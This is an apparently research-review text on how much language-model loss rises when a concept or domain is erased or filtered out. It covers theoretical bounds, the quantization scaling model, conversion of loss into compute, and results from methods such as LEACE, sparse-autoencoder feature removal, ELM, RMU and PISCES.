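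Now suppose the predictor's weight on the medical distribution must stay at 0.001 regardless of the preceding text. The fixed weight adds almost 1 bit of loss on every token, the same as on the first. Over 1,000 tokens, the added loss is about 999 bits, a hundred times the total for the predictor that could use the evidence. If the two distributions overlapped less, the added loss per token could approach 9.97 bits.

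Concepts that last only briefly fall between these cases, because the predictor has fewer tokens in which to use what it infers. Suppose the concept is present in one in a thousand passages and the predictor can detect where each passage starts. The limit is 0.1 bits per token for passages of 100 tokens and about 1 bit per token for passages of ten. Removing information about a lie confined to one sentence can therefore add much more loss per token than removing information about the topic of a long article, even if the two are equally rare and the predictor is allowed to infer both.

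A stricter version of the ban requires that the information behind a prediction reveal nothing about the concept. *Fundamental Limits and Tradeoffs in Invariant Representation Learning* (Zhao, Dan and colleagues, 2020) derives a lower bound on the resulting loss for a yes-or-no target and a yes-or-no attribute, such as membership of a protected group. In the basic setting, the input determines both, so a predictor that sees the input loses nothing if it isn't given the attribute separately. If it has to use a representation that is independent of the attribute, its average loss is at least Δ × H(A), where H(A) is the entropy of the attribute and Δ is the difference between the two groups in how often the target is "yes". The bound is zero when the target and the attribute are independent.

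For a group that makes up 0.1% of cases and a Δ of 0.5, the bound is only 0.0057 bits. Zhao and colleagues explain that the bound is lower when the groups differ in size because a classifier can concentrate its errors on the smaller group. In the calculation behind the limits for a yes-or-no concept, one arrangement that exactly meets the bound adds about 5 bits per prediction for the small group and 0.0007 bits for everyone else.

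Preventing any inference of the concept can also destroy information that is not about the concept. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* shows that an erased representation can keep everything except the concept when the groups have the same set of probabilities, possibly in a different order. If two groups each have two possible states with probabilities of 70% and 30%, an eraser can merge the two common states and the two rare ones. The result reveals whether the state was common or rare, but not which group it came from. If one group splits 70/30 and the other 50/50, the states can't be matched this way, and perfect erasure must discard other information too. Each bit retained beyond the maximum that perfect erasure allows reveals at least one bit about the concept.

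Suppose that after a removal, the loss on 1,000-token medical documents rises by 0.5 bits per token. By these results, not knowing the topic at the start could explain about 0.01 bits of that increase for an ideal predictor. The rest must come from an inability to infer or use the topic, from lost medical knowledge, or from the model adapting poorly to the change.

### Models that exceed the limits

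All of these limits assume that the predictor adjusts to the loss of the concept and spreads its probability accordingly, which an edited model does not automatically do. Suppose an edit fixes an internal signal at "not medical", and the model then predicts every passage from the ordinary distribution alone. If "patient" has a probability of 1/2 in medical text and 1/100,000 in ordinary text, the loss on it in medical text rises by 15.6 bits, above the limit of 9.97. If the loss on medical tokens rose by this much on average, the increase over a corpus with a medical share of 0.1% would be 0.0156 bits, above the limit of 0.0114. Keeping even a thousandth of the weight on the medical distribution would have kept both increases within the limits.

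Any refitted language model has a simpler upper limit on its loss, because it can always ignore the context and predict each token from its overall frequency. In the *LEACE* experiments on erasing parts of speech, three of the four edited Pythia models had a higher loss than this limit, which lost information alone cannot explain.

*LEACE* also includes a small test of refitting, on a classifier that predicts people's professions from short biographies. The classifier's accuracy was 79.3% with the original vectors, 77.3% after the researchers erased gender from them, and 78.1% after they refitted the classifier to the edited vectors. Refitting recovered 0.8 of the 2 percentage points lost, but it also brought back much of the bias. The gap between men and women in how often the classifier correctly identified their profession fell from 0.198 to 0.084 after erasure, then rose to 0.158 after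 refitting. This is consistent with the refitted classifier relying more on remaining cues that correlate with gender. The accuracy figures do not convert into bits of loss.

Leaving medical text out of training can push loss above the limits for another reason. The blend stays within them because it includes a distribution for medical text and lacks only the information about whether the current text is medical. A model trained without medical text has no such distribution to include. Its loss on a drug name depends on how well it can predict the name from spelling and general knowledge, and the rarity of medical text does not limit that loss.

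## How much skill and training compute a small average loss represents

The average loss of language models falls smoothly as developers train them with more parameters, data and computing power. Much of what the models learn seems less gradual. For example, a model either knows the capital of Mongolia or doesn't. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) accounts for both by proposing that the smooth curve is the sum of many sudden improvements, each confined to a small share of text. If this is right, a tiny change in average loss can correspond to a whole skill.

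### Skills learned in order of use

Michaud and colleagues suppose that predicting text requires many separate skills and pieces of knowledge, which they call quanta. In their theory, a model has either learned a quantum or it hasn't, and a well-trained model learns quanta in order of how much they reduce the average loss. The theory also assumes that the quanta's frequencies of use follow a power law, so predicting text requires a few quanta constantly and most of them very rarely.

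If we rank the quanta from most to least used, the share of tokens that depend on the kth one is:

p_k = k^−(α+1) / ζ(α+1)

The positive number α sets how quickly use falls off with rank, and ζ(α+1), a value of the Riemann zeta function, makes the shares add up to 1. In the simplest version of the theory, each token depends on a single quantum, and learning that quantum lowers the loss on its tokens from b to a. A model that has learned the first n quanta then has an average loss of about:

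L_n ≈ a + (b − a) × n^−α / (α × ζ(α+1))

The second term comes from tokens whose quantum the model hasn't learned yet. Learning the kth quantum lowers the average loss by (b − a) × p_k. Thousands of these drops, each slightly smaller than the one before, look like a smooth curve. Removing the quantum later raises the average loss by the same amount, which is the domain's share of tokens times the increase in loss on that domain.

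The theory also links loss to model size and training data. If every quantum takes up the same number of parameters, *n* is proportional to the parameter count, and the loss in excess of *a* falls as that count raised to the power −α. If instead a quantum must appear a fixed number of times in the training data before a model learns it, the exponent for training data is α/(α+1), which is slightly smaller than α.

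### One rare skill and the long tail

Suppose that α is 0.1, so the frequencies are proportional to k^−1.1, and that losing a skill adds 1 bit to the loss each time the text requires that skill. The table shows the resulting increases in average loss.

| Skills lost | Share of all use | Average loss increase (bits per token) |
|---|---|---|
| The most common skill | 9.4% | 0.094 |
| The skill ranked 1,000th | 0.0047% | 0.000047 |
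| Skills ranked 1,001st to 2,000th | 3.2% | 0.032 |
| All skills rarer than the 1,000th | 47% | 0.47 |
| All skills rarer than the 1,000,000th | 24% | 0.24 |

Predicting text requires the 1,000th most common skill about once every 21,000 tokens, so a developer who suppresses only that skill can fairly call the increase in average loss negligible. But the same reasoning applies to each of the next thousand skills, and losing all of them would add 0.032 bits to the average loss. Skills rarer than the 1,000th account for nearly half of all skill use.

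Two models can also have the same average loss but lack different skills. If a model has learned the 10,000 most common skills, losing the 1,000th most common would raise its average loss about as much as losing the 13 rarest of them.

When α is 0.1, a model has to learn 1,024 times as many of the skills on this list to halve the part of its loss that comes from skills it lacks.

### Evidence for discrete skills

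Michaud and colleagues first tested the theory on artificial data with 500 subtasks. In each, a small neural network had to report whether the sum of three particular bits, out of 100, was odd or even. Subtask frequencies followed a power law with α = 0.4. As the network size or the amount of data increased, the average loss fell roughly as a power law. The loss on each subtask stayed level and then dropped, generally earlier for the more common subtasks. The experiment confirms that the mechanism can produce a smooth curve, but the researchers had built the discrete skills into the data.

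The evidence from ordinary text is weaker. "The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling" measured the loss of seven Pythia models on about 10 million tokens. Among the first six, the average loss fell in proportion to the number of parameters raised to the power −0.083. On some tokens the loss dropped abruptly at one model size, but on most it improved at several sizes. The paper suggests that these tokens depend on several quanta (discrete skills) at once, but concedes that it might be simpler to assume that learning is gradual.

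"The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling" looked for quanta, the discrete skills in its theory, by grouping 10,000 tokens according to whether they would push a model's parameters in similar directions during training. One group consisted of continuations of number sequences. If the groups are quanta, the theory predicts that their sizes should fall with rank as a power law with an exponent of −1.08. The measured exponent was −1.24, give or take at least 0.2. The test used the smallest Pythia model and only tokens that the model already predicted almost perfectly, so it provides little evidence about rare skills.

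*Olmo Hybrid* (2026) builds on the theory to study how the range of functions a network can express affects its scaling. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) cites work by Kangaslahti and colleagues, who split a language model's loss by groups of examples and found breakthroughs that the average had hidden. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) objects that researchers can identify quanta only after training, that the quanta they find often don't match interpretable skills, and that the theory typically treats skills as independent.

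The effect of removing a skill depends heavily on whether it is independent of the model's other skills. If multiplication relies on addition, a model that loses addition will also do worse on text that calls for multiplication, and the average loss will rise by more than addition's own share. If the model has another way to get the same answer, the loss will rise by less.

A smooth power law can also arise without discrete skills. In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) use two exponents measured from the text to predict how quickly loss falls with more training data. The first describes how fast uncertainty about the next token shrinks as the context gets longer, and the second describes how fast the correlation between two tokens weakens with the distance between them. Dividing the first by twice the second gives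 a predicted exponent for the loss of 0.19 for a collection of simple stories and 0.14 for Wikipedia articles. The losses of their trained models fell at close to these rates.

On their account, more data lets a model use words further back in the text. Ten times more data makes the useful context three to four times longer on both collections. The last improvements in average loss might then come partly from better use of long passages on every subject. If so, they would not divide neatly into rare skills that someone could remove one at a time.

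### "The last bits are deepest"

*The Scaling Hypothesis*, by Gwern Branwen, describes training as a series of ever smaller gains. A model that guesses at random needs 8 bits per character. Learning how common each letter is brings this down to about 5 bits, and learning words and which ones go together brings it below 3. At around 2 bits, the model's sentences have started to make sense, and every further 0.1 bits takes more training than the last. Branwen puts human performance at about 0.7 bits, which leaves models a gap of more than 0.4 bits to close.

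Branwen argues that this gap contains most of what people mean by understanding. Once a model predicts the common patterns well, it can improve only on difficult passages. Predicting these can require knowing that ice cream put in a freezer will freeze, or keeping track of what a dozen scheming dinner guests want from one another. Each such advance improves the prediction of a few texts very slightly, so the last bits of loss reduction are the most valuable.

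The essay supports this with an analogy to human decisions. Nearly everyone can pick up a mug or walk down stairs, and actions like these make up most of life. People differ more in how they handle rare choices, and one bad decision out of millions can put someone in prison. A small improvement in the average quality of someone's decisions could therefore matter a lot if it came from handling those rare choices better.

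Branwen called the argument "logically impeccable" but had never found it convincing either. It shows that a model with a low enough loss would have to be intelligent, but not that training could reach that loss. There might not be enough text, or the network's design might be unable to represent abstract ideas. A model might also keep lowering its loss by absorbing more facts without ever learning to reason. Branwen concluded from GPT-3 that scaling would have worked after all, and that researchers had lacked only the data and computing power.

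Branwen makes a good case that a very small part of the average loss can reflect valuable abilities, but an evaluator who sees an increase of 0.001 bits after a removal can't tell from it whether the model has lost reasoning or trivia. The quantization model ranks skills by how much they lower the loss, and a rare skill isn't always a deep one. The birthplace of a minor footballer might come up as often as a particular method of proof, and losing either could add the same amount to the average.

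### Rare tasks planted in training data

Researchers can test part of this argument by planting a rare skill in the training data. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) did this in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, using OLMo models of 4 million to 4 billion parameters. They picked 100 random tokens from the vocabulary and gave them a hidden numerical order. One task was to compare two tokens by that order, and the other was to add their hidden numbers, with the total wrapping around as on a clock. Each task had 10,000 possible examples, and the researchers kept half for testing, so a model that had only memorized its training examples would fail.

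Task frequency ranged from about 1,000 examples per batch of training text to one example every ten batches. A batch held roughly 4.2 million tokens, so the lowest frequency was about one example per 42 million tokens. In the power-law example above, the skill ranked about 1,000,000th has that frequency.

Larger models learned the rare tasks much better than smaller ones, and models learned common tasks before rare ones, as the quantization model predicts. On the addition task, only larger models trained on it fairly often went from memorizing examples to solving new ones.

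These skills barely change the average loss. In one comparison, the hidden order came up about ten times per batch, and larger models learned it faster than smaller ones. If knowing the order saves 1 bit per example, learning it lowers the average loss by about 0.0000024 bits per token. Testing the task directly would easily detect the skill.

Huang and colleagues also found that the spacing of examples affects what a model learns, even when the total number stays the same. When they presented examples in clusters, such as 100 every 100 batches instead of one in every batch, models did worse on the task as the gaps grew longer. They attribute this to small models forgetting a rare task between clusters, because updates from ordinary text overwrite what the models have just learned. These updates often overlapped with the direction that mattered for the task in a model with 20 million parameters,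 but were almost unrelated to it in a model with a billion.

The simplest quantization model leaves out this kind of forgetting because it includes only how often a skill comes up. It also attributes the failures of small models to a lack of capacity. Huang and colleagues argue that a small model may have the capacity to represent a rare task and still not learn it, because more common tasks compete for the same parameters.

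The experiment is good evidence that a real skill can account for almost none of the average loss. It is much weaker evidence on whether the last bits are the deepest, because comparing and adding hidden numbers are simple operations. The researchers didn't test larger language models, and they chose frequencies similar to those of tasks that OLMo learns from ordinary text.

### Uneven gains behind the average

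Additional training also lowers loss more on some natural domains than on others. Held and colleagues divide the loss on one kind of text by the loss on a reference kind, then fit a power law, which they call a relative scaling law, to how that ratio changes with training compute. The exponent is negative if the gap between the two losses is closing and positive if it is widening.

On exam questions, most gaps narrowed as computing power increased. Among models trained on openly licensed text, the humanities were 29% behind science and engineering with the least computing power and within 5% with a hundred times as much. Some gaps between written English from different countries widened. Each tenfold increase in computing power left Nigerian and Sri Lankan English a further 0.3 to 0.9% behind US English, while Canadian English caught up by 0.3 to 0.5%. Varieties with more speakers online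 tended to improve faster. Held and colleagues caution that nobody has studied closely how loss on these varieties relates to how useful a model is to the people who write them.

A small improvement in the average can also result from large changes on individual tokens that mostly cancel out. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested a training method that hides random tokens from the model in a second copy of each text. The method lowered the average loss of their largest model, which has 1.4 billion parameters, by 0.9%, from 3.347 to 3.317 nats. The loss fell by at least 1 nat on 6.6% of tokens and rose by at least 1 nat on 5.4%. Some of these changes would probably appear between any two separately trained models.

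The tokens that improved most had no subject in common. Many were ordinary words, punctuation marks or word endings that followed unusual text, such as a rare name or garbled web text. The model also did better on six of eight measures of performance on other tasks. It gained 10.2 percentage points on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, and 2.2 on SciQ, a set of science questions. A change of less than 1% in average loss can thus accompany a noticeable change in what a model can do, although the gain varies a lot between tests.

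### Converting loss into compute

To make small changes in loss easier to interpret, researchers often restate them as amounts of training. Suppose the loss of a series of unmodified models follows the curve loss = a × C^−β, where C is the computing power used in training, or compute. The compute at which an unmodified model would have the higher loss, as a fraction of the original compute, is:

compute ratio = (new loss / old loss)^(−1/β)

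Because β is small, a large increase in compute reduces loss only slightly. A small increase in loss is therefore equivalent to training with much less compute, as the table shows.

| Rise in loss | Equivalent cut in compute, β = 0.05 | β = 0.10 | β = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2% | 1% | 0.7% |
| 1% | 18% | 9% | 6% |
| 10% | 85% | 61% | 47% |

The curve for GPT-3 that Branwen quotes has an exponent of 0.048. It predicts a loss of 1.73 for GPT-3 and 1.24, only 28% lower, for a model with a thousand times the compute. A model with a loss 1% higher than GPT-3's would need about 19% less compute.

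A small rise in average loss looks more serious when converted into compute. Suppose a model has a loss of 3 bits per token and an exponent of 0.05, and a removal adds 1 bit per token in one domain and nothing elsewhere. If the domain makes up 0.1% of the text, the average loss rises by 0.033%, which is equivalent to training with 0.7% less compute. If it makes up 1%, the equivalent is 6.4% less compute. For a $100 million training run whose whole cost is compute, these reductions are worth $700,000 and $6.4 million. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports a penalty of this kind for one removal method, which slowed training on general knowledge by 6%.

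Someone who wanted to restore the removed domain could train the model on text from that domain, which would probably take much less compute than the conversion from average loss implies. Huang and colleagues similarly suggest that, for rare tasks, showing a model more examples of the task may be more efficient than building a larger model.

The edited model would have different abilities from an unmodified model with the same average loss, because the edited model has lost a particular domain, while the unmodified model is slightly worse at many things.

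### Floors, separate domains and extrapolation

The simple curve ignores the entropy of the text, so researchers often add a constant L₀ for this irreducible loss: loss = L₀ + a × C^−β. The compute ratio then depends on the loss above the floor:

compute ratio = ((new loss − L₀) / (old loss − L₀))^(−1/β)

If a model's loss is 3 bits, of which 2 are irreducible, a rise of 0.03 bits is 1% of the total but 3% of the part above the floor. A curve with a floor needs a larger exponent to fit the same models. An exponent of 0.15 gives it the same slope at 3 bits as the original curve, which has an exponent of 0.05, so the rise still corresponds to 18% less compute. Keeping the exponent at 0.05 in the new formula would wrongly give 45%.

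The unknown floor makes little difference for small increases in loss, as long as the curve has the right slope, but it matters a lot for predictions about much larger models. Without a floor, about 3,300 times as much compute would bring the loss in this example down to 2 bits, whereas no amount of compute would reach 2 bits if that were the floor.

Each domain needs its own curve relating loss to training compute. The losses that Held and colleagues report for one series of models imply exponents of about 0.10 for science and engineering questions and 0.15 for humanities questions, if we ignore any floor on the loss. A 10% rise in loss is then equivalent to training with about 62% less compute for science and engineering and 48% less for humanities.

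The difference between the average and a damaged domain is far larger. In the earlier example, the loss in a domain that makes up 0.1% of the text rose from 3 to 4 bits, and the resulting rise in average loss was equivalent to training with 0.7% less compute. If the domain's own curve also has an exponent of 0.05, the rise in the domain's loss is equivalent to 99.7% less compute. With an exponent of 0.10, it is still equivalent to 94% less. Anyone who reports the effect of a removal as lost compute therefore has to state which text the loss was measured on, just as they would when reporting the loss itself.

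A conversion is most reliable when the higher loss falls within the range measured in trained models. The average loss usually does, because a slightly damaged large model can be compared with slightly smaller intact ones. The loss on a damaged domain may fall outside that range. In the series from Held and colleagues, the smallest compute budget gave the highest humanities loss, 3.16 bits per byte. If a removal raised the loss above that, no model in the series would be equivalent, and the estimate would depend on extending the curve to smaller, untested budgets.

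A curve fitted to smaller models may not hold for larger ones. The largest of the seven Pythia models didn't fit the curve for the other six, and Michaud and colleagues left it out when they calculated the exponent. Data can also run out before compute does. Xu and colleagues trained models repeatedly on the same 100 million to 400 million tokens and compared the results with the Chinchilla law, a common formula with separate terms for model size and data. Under that formula, having less data should raise every model's loss by the same amount, but the increase was greater for larger models. When data is the limit, more compute may not make up for a higher loss at all. Xu and colleagues therefore express the gain from their training method in terms of data, as equivalent to having about 1.3 times as much unique text.

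## What happens when a concept is erased from a trained model

When researchers erase a concept from a trained network, the rest of the network still works as if the concept were there. The resulting increase in loss therefore comes from both the missing information and the disruption to the network, and separating the two effects takes careful comparisons. The best-documented case is part of speech, which helps predict almost all text.

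### Erasing part of speech

The procedure in *LEACE*, known by the same name, edits the activations at a layer in three steps. It first "whitens" them, which means recombining and rescaling the numbers in each vector so that they are uncorrelated and vary equally in every direction. It then finds the directions in which the whitened vectors vary together with the part-of-speech labels, and sets every vector to the average value along those directions. Finally, it undoes the whitening. An activation x becomes:

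x − W⁺PW(x − μ)

Here μ is the average activation, W whitens the activations, P picks out the directions correlated with the labels, and W⁺ reverses the whitening. The paper proves that, of all the projections that remove the correlation with the labels, this one moves the activations least in mean squared distance. For a yes-or-no label, the result is the same as predicting the label from the activation by linear regression, then subtracting from each number in the activation the part that the predicted label accounts for.

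Editing one layer changes the input to the next, so the researchers fitted each edit to activations that the earlier edits had changed. They labelled the text with an automatic tagger, fitted the edits on about 4.2 million tokens and measured the loss on another 4.2 million. The table gives the results in bits per byte for Meta's LLaMA models and for Pythia, a family of research models from EleutherAI.

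| Model | Unedited | Random erasure | LEACE | SAL | Token frequencies only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 13B | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.84 | 3.26 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 160M | 0.90 | 0.99 | 2.79 | 3.53 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 | 3.44 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.64 | 0.66 | 3.57 | 4.17 | 2.66 |
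| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 4.69 | 2.66 |

LLaMA 7B's loss rose by 1.04 bits per byte. If tokens average four bytes, that is about 4.2 bits per token, which typically cuts the probability of the correct token to about an eighteenth of its original value.

The average increase of 1.04 bits per byte is easy to see because the domain of part of speech is nearly the whole corpus. Even if the concept helped with only 80% of the text and the edit did no harm elsewhere, the increase within the domain would be 1.30 bits per byte, not much more than the average. By the same calculation, if a concept's domain were 0.1% of the text, the increase within the domain would be a thousand times the average.

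Another experiment confirms that prediction depends on part of speech throughout training. In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) measured how much more sensitive the loss is to small changes along directions that encode a concept than along directions that encode arbitrary labels. In Pythia-1B, this extra sensitivity for part of speech peaked early in training, then declined but stayed above zero. Sensitivity to small changes doesn't show how much removing the directions entirely would raise the loss.

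### Random erasure and collateral damage

Almost any interference with a network makes it somewhat worse, so the researchers also erased random directions, as many at each layer as LEACE removes. This left the prediction loss of all three LLaMA models unchanged to two decimal places. Pythia 160M's loss rose from 0.90 to 0.99, so in a small model some of the damage comes simply from having fewer dimensions.

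Erasing random directions controls for the number of directions removed but not for how much the network uses them. A random direction usually carries little information that helps predict the next token. A stricter control would erase directions that matter as much for prediction as the part-of-speech directions but encode something else. The random erasures show that removing a few dimensions doesn't generally cause such large increases in loss, but not that the increases are due to part of speech alone.

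The SAL column shows how much the choice of method matters. SAL (spectral attribute removal), an older method, also prevents a linear classifier from recovering the labels, but it ignores correlations between the numbers in an activation vector, so it changes the vectors more than necessary. It raised LLaMA 7B's loss to 3.24 bits per byte, compared with 1.73 for LEACE. The extra 1.51 bits reflect harm to things other than the concept. LEACE may cause some of this harm too, since it provably moves the activations least but isn't guaranteed to harm prediction least.

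Unintended damage from erasing a concept can also mislead researchers about where a network uses it. A separate test edited BERT, an earlier language model that fills in missing words, one layer at a time. LEACE removed 17 dimensions and had its largest effect at layer 11, while an older iterative method removed 360 and had its largest effect at layer 6.

Lost information cannot explain the whole increase for Pythia 12B, because its loss after the erasure is 3.20 bits per byte, higher than the 2.66 of a predictor that uses only token frequencies. The increase on the same text also varied widely among the four Pythia models, from 1.55 bits per byte for the 1.4B model to 2.93 for the 6.9B model. The information that part of speech adds to the words themselves should not vary so much between models.

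The paper calls for experiments on concepts "much narrower than part-of-speech", with tests of behavior as well as loss. Guerner and colleagues used the same method to erase one such concept, verb number. On their main measure, which discounts correlated features, erasure removed 78% of the information about number in GPT-2 Large and 76% in Llama 2. Essentially all the other information about the next word remained. When they erased opinions about aspects of a restaurant, such as its food or noise, less of the other information remained, in one case only 60%.

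Guerner and colleagues ran these tests only in contexts where the concept applied. They note that erasing the concept in other contexts is trivial, because a singular or plural verb is so unlikely to come next. Their results therefore apply only to that domain and don't include an average over ordinary text.

### Loss inside and outside the domain

Few experiments measure loss both inside and outside a target domain. Pochinkov and Schoots (2024) measured both in *Dissecting Language Models*, where they removed the ability to predict computer code. They scored each neuron by dividing its average activation on code by its average activation on general text. They then deleted the highest-scoring 2% of neurons, recalculated the scores and repeated the process, partly because other neurons can take over the role of deleted ones.

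In Meta's OPT-6.7B, perplexity on code had risen 64-fold by the time perplexity on general text had doubled. Prediction loss had therefore risen by 6 bits per token on code and 1 bit per token on general text. The general text came from the Pile, a large mixed collection, after the researchers had filtered out most of its code.

The edit was highly selective by this comparison, yet most of the increase in average loss would come from text outside the domain, so the average alone would mostly measure collateral damage. If code makes up 10% of a corpus, roughly its share of the Pile, the average rises by 0.1 × 6 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.5 bits per token, of which 0.9 come from other text. If code makes up 1%, the average rises by 1.05 bits, of which 0.99 come from other text.

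Pochinkov and Schoots found it harder to remove Python while keeping other programming languages than to remove code while keeping general text. One would expect this if closely related domains share more neurons.

Human languages are convenient test domains because their boundaries are clear. In *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, Deng, Wan and colleagues (2025) used sparse autoencoders to look for directions in the activations that respond mainly to one language. Sparse autoencoders are separate networks that rewrite each activation as a sum of a few "features", many of which correspond to a recognizable subject or pattern. For each language, the researchers removed the two features most specific to it from one layer at a time and measured the loss on translations of the same sentences into ten languages.

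Removing a language's features raised loss far more in that language than in the others. Removing the French features from Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, barely changed loss on Japanese at any layer. Loss on Spanish rose substantially at some layers, and at several of these, one of the two French features was also among the top two for Spanish. At some layers, removing both French features raised French loss by much more than the sum of the increases from removing each one alone. This would happen if each feature could partly stand in for the other.

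Deng and colleagues cite a figure of about 3% for the multilingual share of Llama 3's training data. If loss on those languages rose by 1 bit per token, the average loss on a corpus with that mix would rise by only 0.03 bits per token.

English doesn't fit the pattern. In the same kind of test on Llama 3.1 8B, *LangFIR* (2026) found that removing two English features left the loss almost unchanged at most layers, even though the model clearly relies on English. The paper suggests that the model spreads its knowledge of English over many features, so removing two has little effect. The small increase therefore probably reflects an incomplete removal.

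Higher loss in a language doesn't guarantee lower scores on a task in that language. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) found that suppressing language-specific features changed perplexity but did not reliably change accuracy on XWinograd, a reasoning test available in several languages. Suppressing them at every layer could disrupt accuracy considerably, but suppressing them only in the middle layers had a negligible effect.

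### Removing biology features

Hazardous biology is closer to what developers want to suppress. Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024), in *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, edited two small Gemma models and measured the loss increase on 50,000 tokens of general web text. They tested the target knowledge with multiple-choice questions from WMDP, a benchmark about weapons of mass destruction. To screen out lucky guesses, they kept only the questions a model answered correctly in all 24 orders of the four options.

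One experiment used a single feature that responds to text about evolution and natural selection, and a question about antibiotic resistance in bats. Setting the feature to zero had no noticeable effect. The model gave the wrong answer only when the feature was forced to a strongly negative value, around −18 to −20, whenever it was active. At that point, loss on web text had hardly risen. Changing other features that were active on the same question either had no effect on the answer or caused much wider damage.

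The researchers then edited 10 to 50 features at once and compared the results with RMU, a method that retrains part of a model to scramble its activations on hazardous text while preserving them on ordinary text. The two methods could lower the WMDP score by similar amounts. Editing features seemed to increase average loss on web text less than RMU did, but it reduced accuracy more on unrelated questions about history, geography, computer science and aging.

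The loss is low partly because the edit has no effect on most general text. Farrell and colleagues discarded features that were active on more than about 1% of tokens in ordinary Wikipedia text, and the edit does nothing where its features are inactive. The sample of web text was also small. If a subject makes up 0.01% of the web, 50,000 tokens would include only about five from that subject.

The drop in WMDP scores is an imperfect measure of lost knowledge. One of the models could correctly answer 23% of the selected questions from the options alone, whatever order they were in. After RMU, the same model chose option A 62% of the time, up from 25%, so part of its lower score may come from a fault in how it chooses answers.

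### Erased subjects and their neighbors

Most studies that erase a whole subject report question-answering accuracy instead of loss. The best ones test the erased subject, related subjects and general knowledge separately.

Gandikota and colleagues' method, ELM, uses the original model as a classifier by running it on a text twice, once with a prefix describing the writer as an expert in the subject and once with a prefix describing a novice. ELM then divides each possible next token's probability under the novice prefix by its probability under the expert prefix, raises this ratio to a power that sets the strength of the edit, and multiplies the token's original probability by the result to get a new target. If a technical term has a probability of 0.2 under the expert prefix and 0.02 under the novice prefix, a power of 1 makes its target a tenth of its original probability, before rescaling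 so that the probabilities sum to 1. ELM is thus designed to raise domain loss, in this example by about 3.3 bits whenever the term comes next.

For Zephyr-7B, an open chat model, ELM lowered accuracy on WMDP's biology questions from 64.4% to 29.7%, where guessing would give 25%. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, fell from 58.5% to 56.6%. Gandikota and colleagues also found slight drops on closely related but harmless subjects, and they list damage to neighboring concepts as a limitation.

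To preserve the model's other abilities, ELM also trains it to keep its original predictions on other text. Without this part of the training, accuracy on the biology questions fell even further, to 24.3%, but MMLU accuracy also fell to 23.6%, about the score expected from random guessing.

Gur-Arieh, Suslik and colleagues (2025) compared ELM, RMU and their own method, PISCES, on 11 concepts, including Harry Potter, baseball and uranium, in *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models*. PISCES uses sparse autoencoders to find which parameters promote words related to the concept, then rewrites only those parameters. The researchers wrote open-ended questions about each concept and about similar subjects, such as *The Lord of the Rings* for Harry Potter. The table gives accuracy after each edit as a percentage of the original model's.

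| Model | Method | Erased concept | Similar subjects | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | ELM | 15.0 | 53.9 | 89.3 |
| Gemma 2 2B | RMU | 21.8 | 77.2 | 92.3 |
| Gemma 2 2B | PISCES | 14.3 | 84.1 | 97.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | ELM | 21.2 | 71.1 | 98.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | RMU | 8.3 | 86.7 | 99.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | PISCES | 7.7 | 87.6 | 99.4 |

Like average loss, a broad exam score can obscure damage in specific subjects. On Llama, ELM lowered the model's MMLU score by less than 2% but its score on subjects similar to the erased concept by 29%. PISCES did better, but it still lowered the score on similar subjects by about 12%, compared with 0.6% on MMLU. Its lead over RMU on Llama is within the margin of error.

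Low accuracy after erasure partly reflected knowledge that the models still held but could not use. Gur-Arieh and colleagues retrained the edited models on text about each concept, after removing passages that contained the answers to the test questions. Accuracy returned to between 79% and 103% of its original level in models edited with ELM or RMU, and to 52% (Gemma) and 65% (Llama) in those edited with PISCES.

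To make erasure more durable, Suslik and colleagues find directions shared by the embeddings of words related to a concept, such as "Hogwarts" and "wand", and subtract them from only those words' embeddings. Used alone on Llama 3.1 8B, the edit lowered multiple-choice accuracy on 18 concepts from 84.4% to 45.8%. Accuracy fell from 92.4% to 85.4% on similar subjects and from 65.0% to 63.6% on MMLU. Combining the edit with RMU lowered accuracy on the concepts to 22.2%. After retraining, accuracy was 47%, compared with 70% for RMU alone.

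As a stricter control than erasing random directions, they added random noise to the same embeddings, scaled it to the size of the real edit on each token, and tuned its overall strength separately. Accuracy on the erased concepts fell only to 76.9%, so the direction of the edit mattered as well as the choice of tokens.

The measured damage to similar subjects also depended on the type of question. After RMU alone, Llama's accuracy on similar subjects fell from 92.4% to 78.0% on multiple-choice questions, but from 79.3% to 44.9% when it had to write the answers itself. Tuning the edits on multiple-choice questions may have made the difference larger.

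The embedding edits changed at most 0.14% of the vocabulary for any one concept, and most of the harm occurred around words closely tied to that concept. With Harry Potter erased, Gemma could still describe Prince Harry. With Valentine's Day erased, Llama could still describe the scent of a rose. But when asked to define romance, it described a style of music, and when asked for a romantic film, it kept repeating itself.

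## What happens when a model is trained without a domain

A model that never saw a domain has no parts that came to rely on it, so its higher loss on that domain mostly reflects what it didn't learn, rather than disruption from editing. Filtering out the domain can also free part of the training budget for other text. To see the whole effect, researchers have to measure loss on the removed domain, on adjacent subjects and on unrelated text.

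### Biology removed from Wikipedia

Shilov and colleagues measured prediction loss on biology, adjacent subjects and general knowledge in models with 254 million parameters, which they trained on 3.7 billion tokens of English Wikipedia. They assigned each article to the topic that Wikipedia's own classifier scored highest. Biology articles made up 3.7% of the tokens. The adjacent subjects were medicine and health, chemistry, and earth and environment. The general-knowledge test used articles on culture, geography, history and society.

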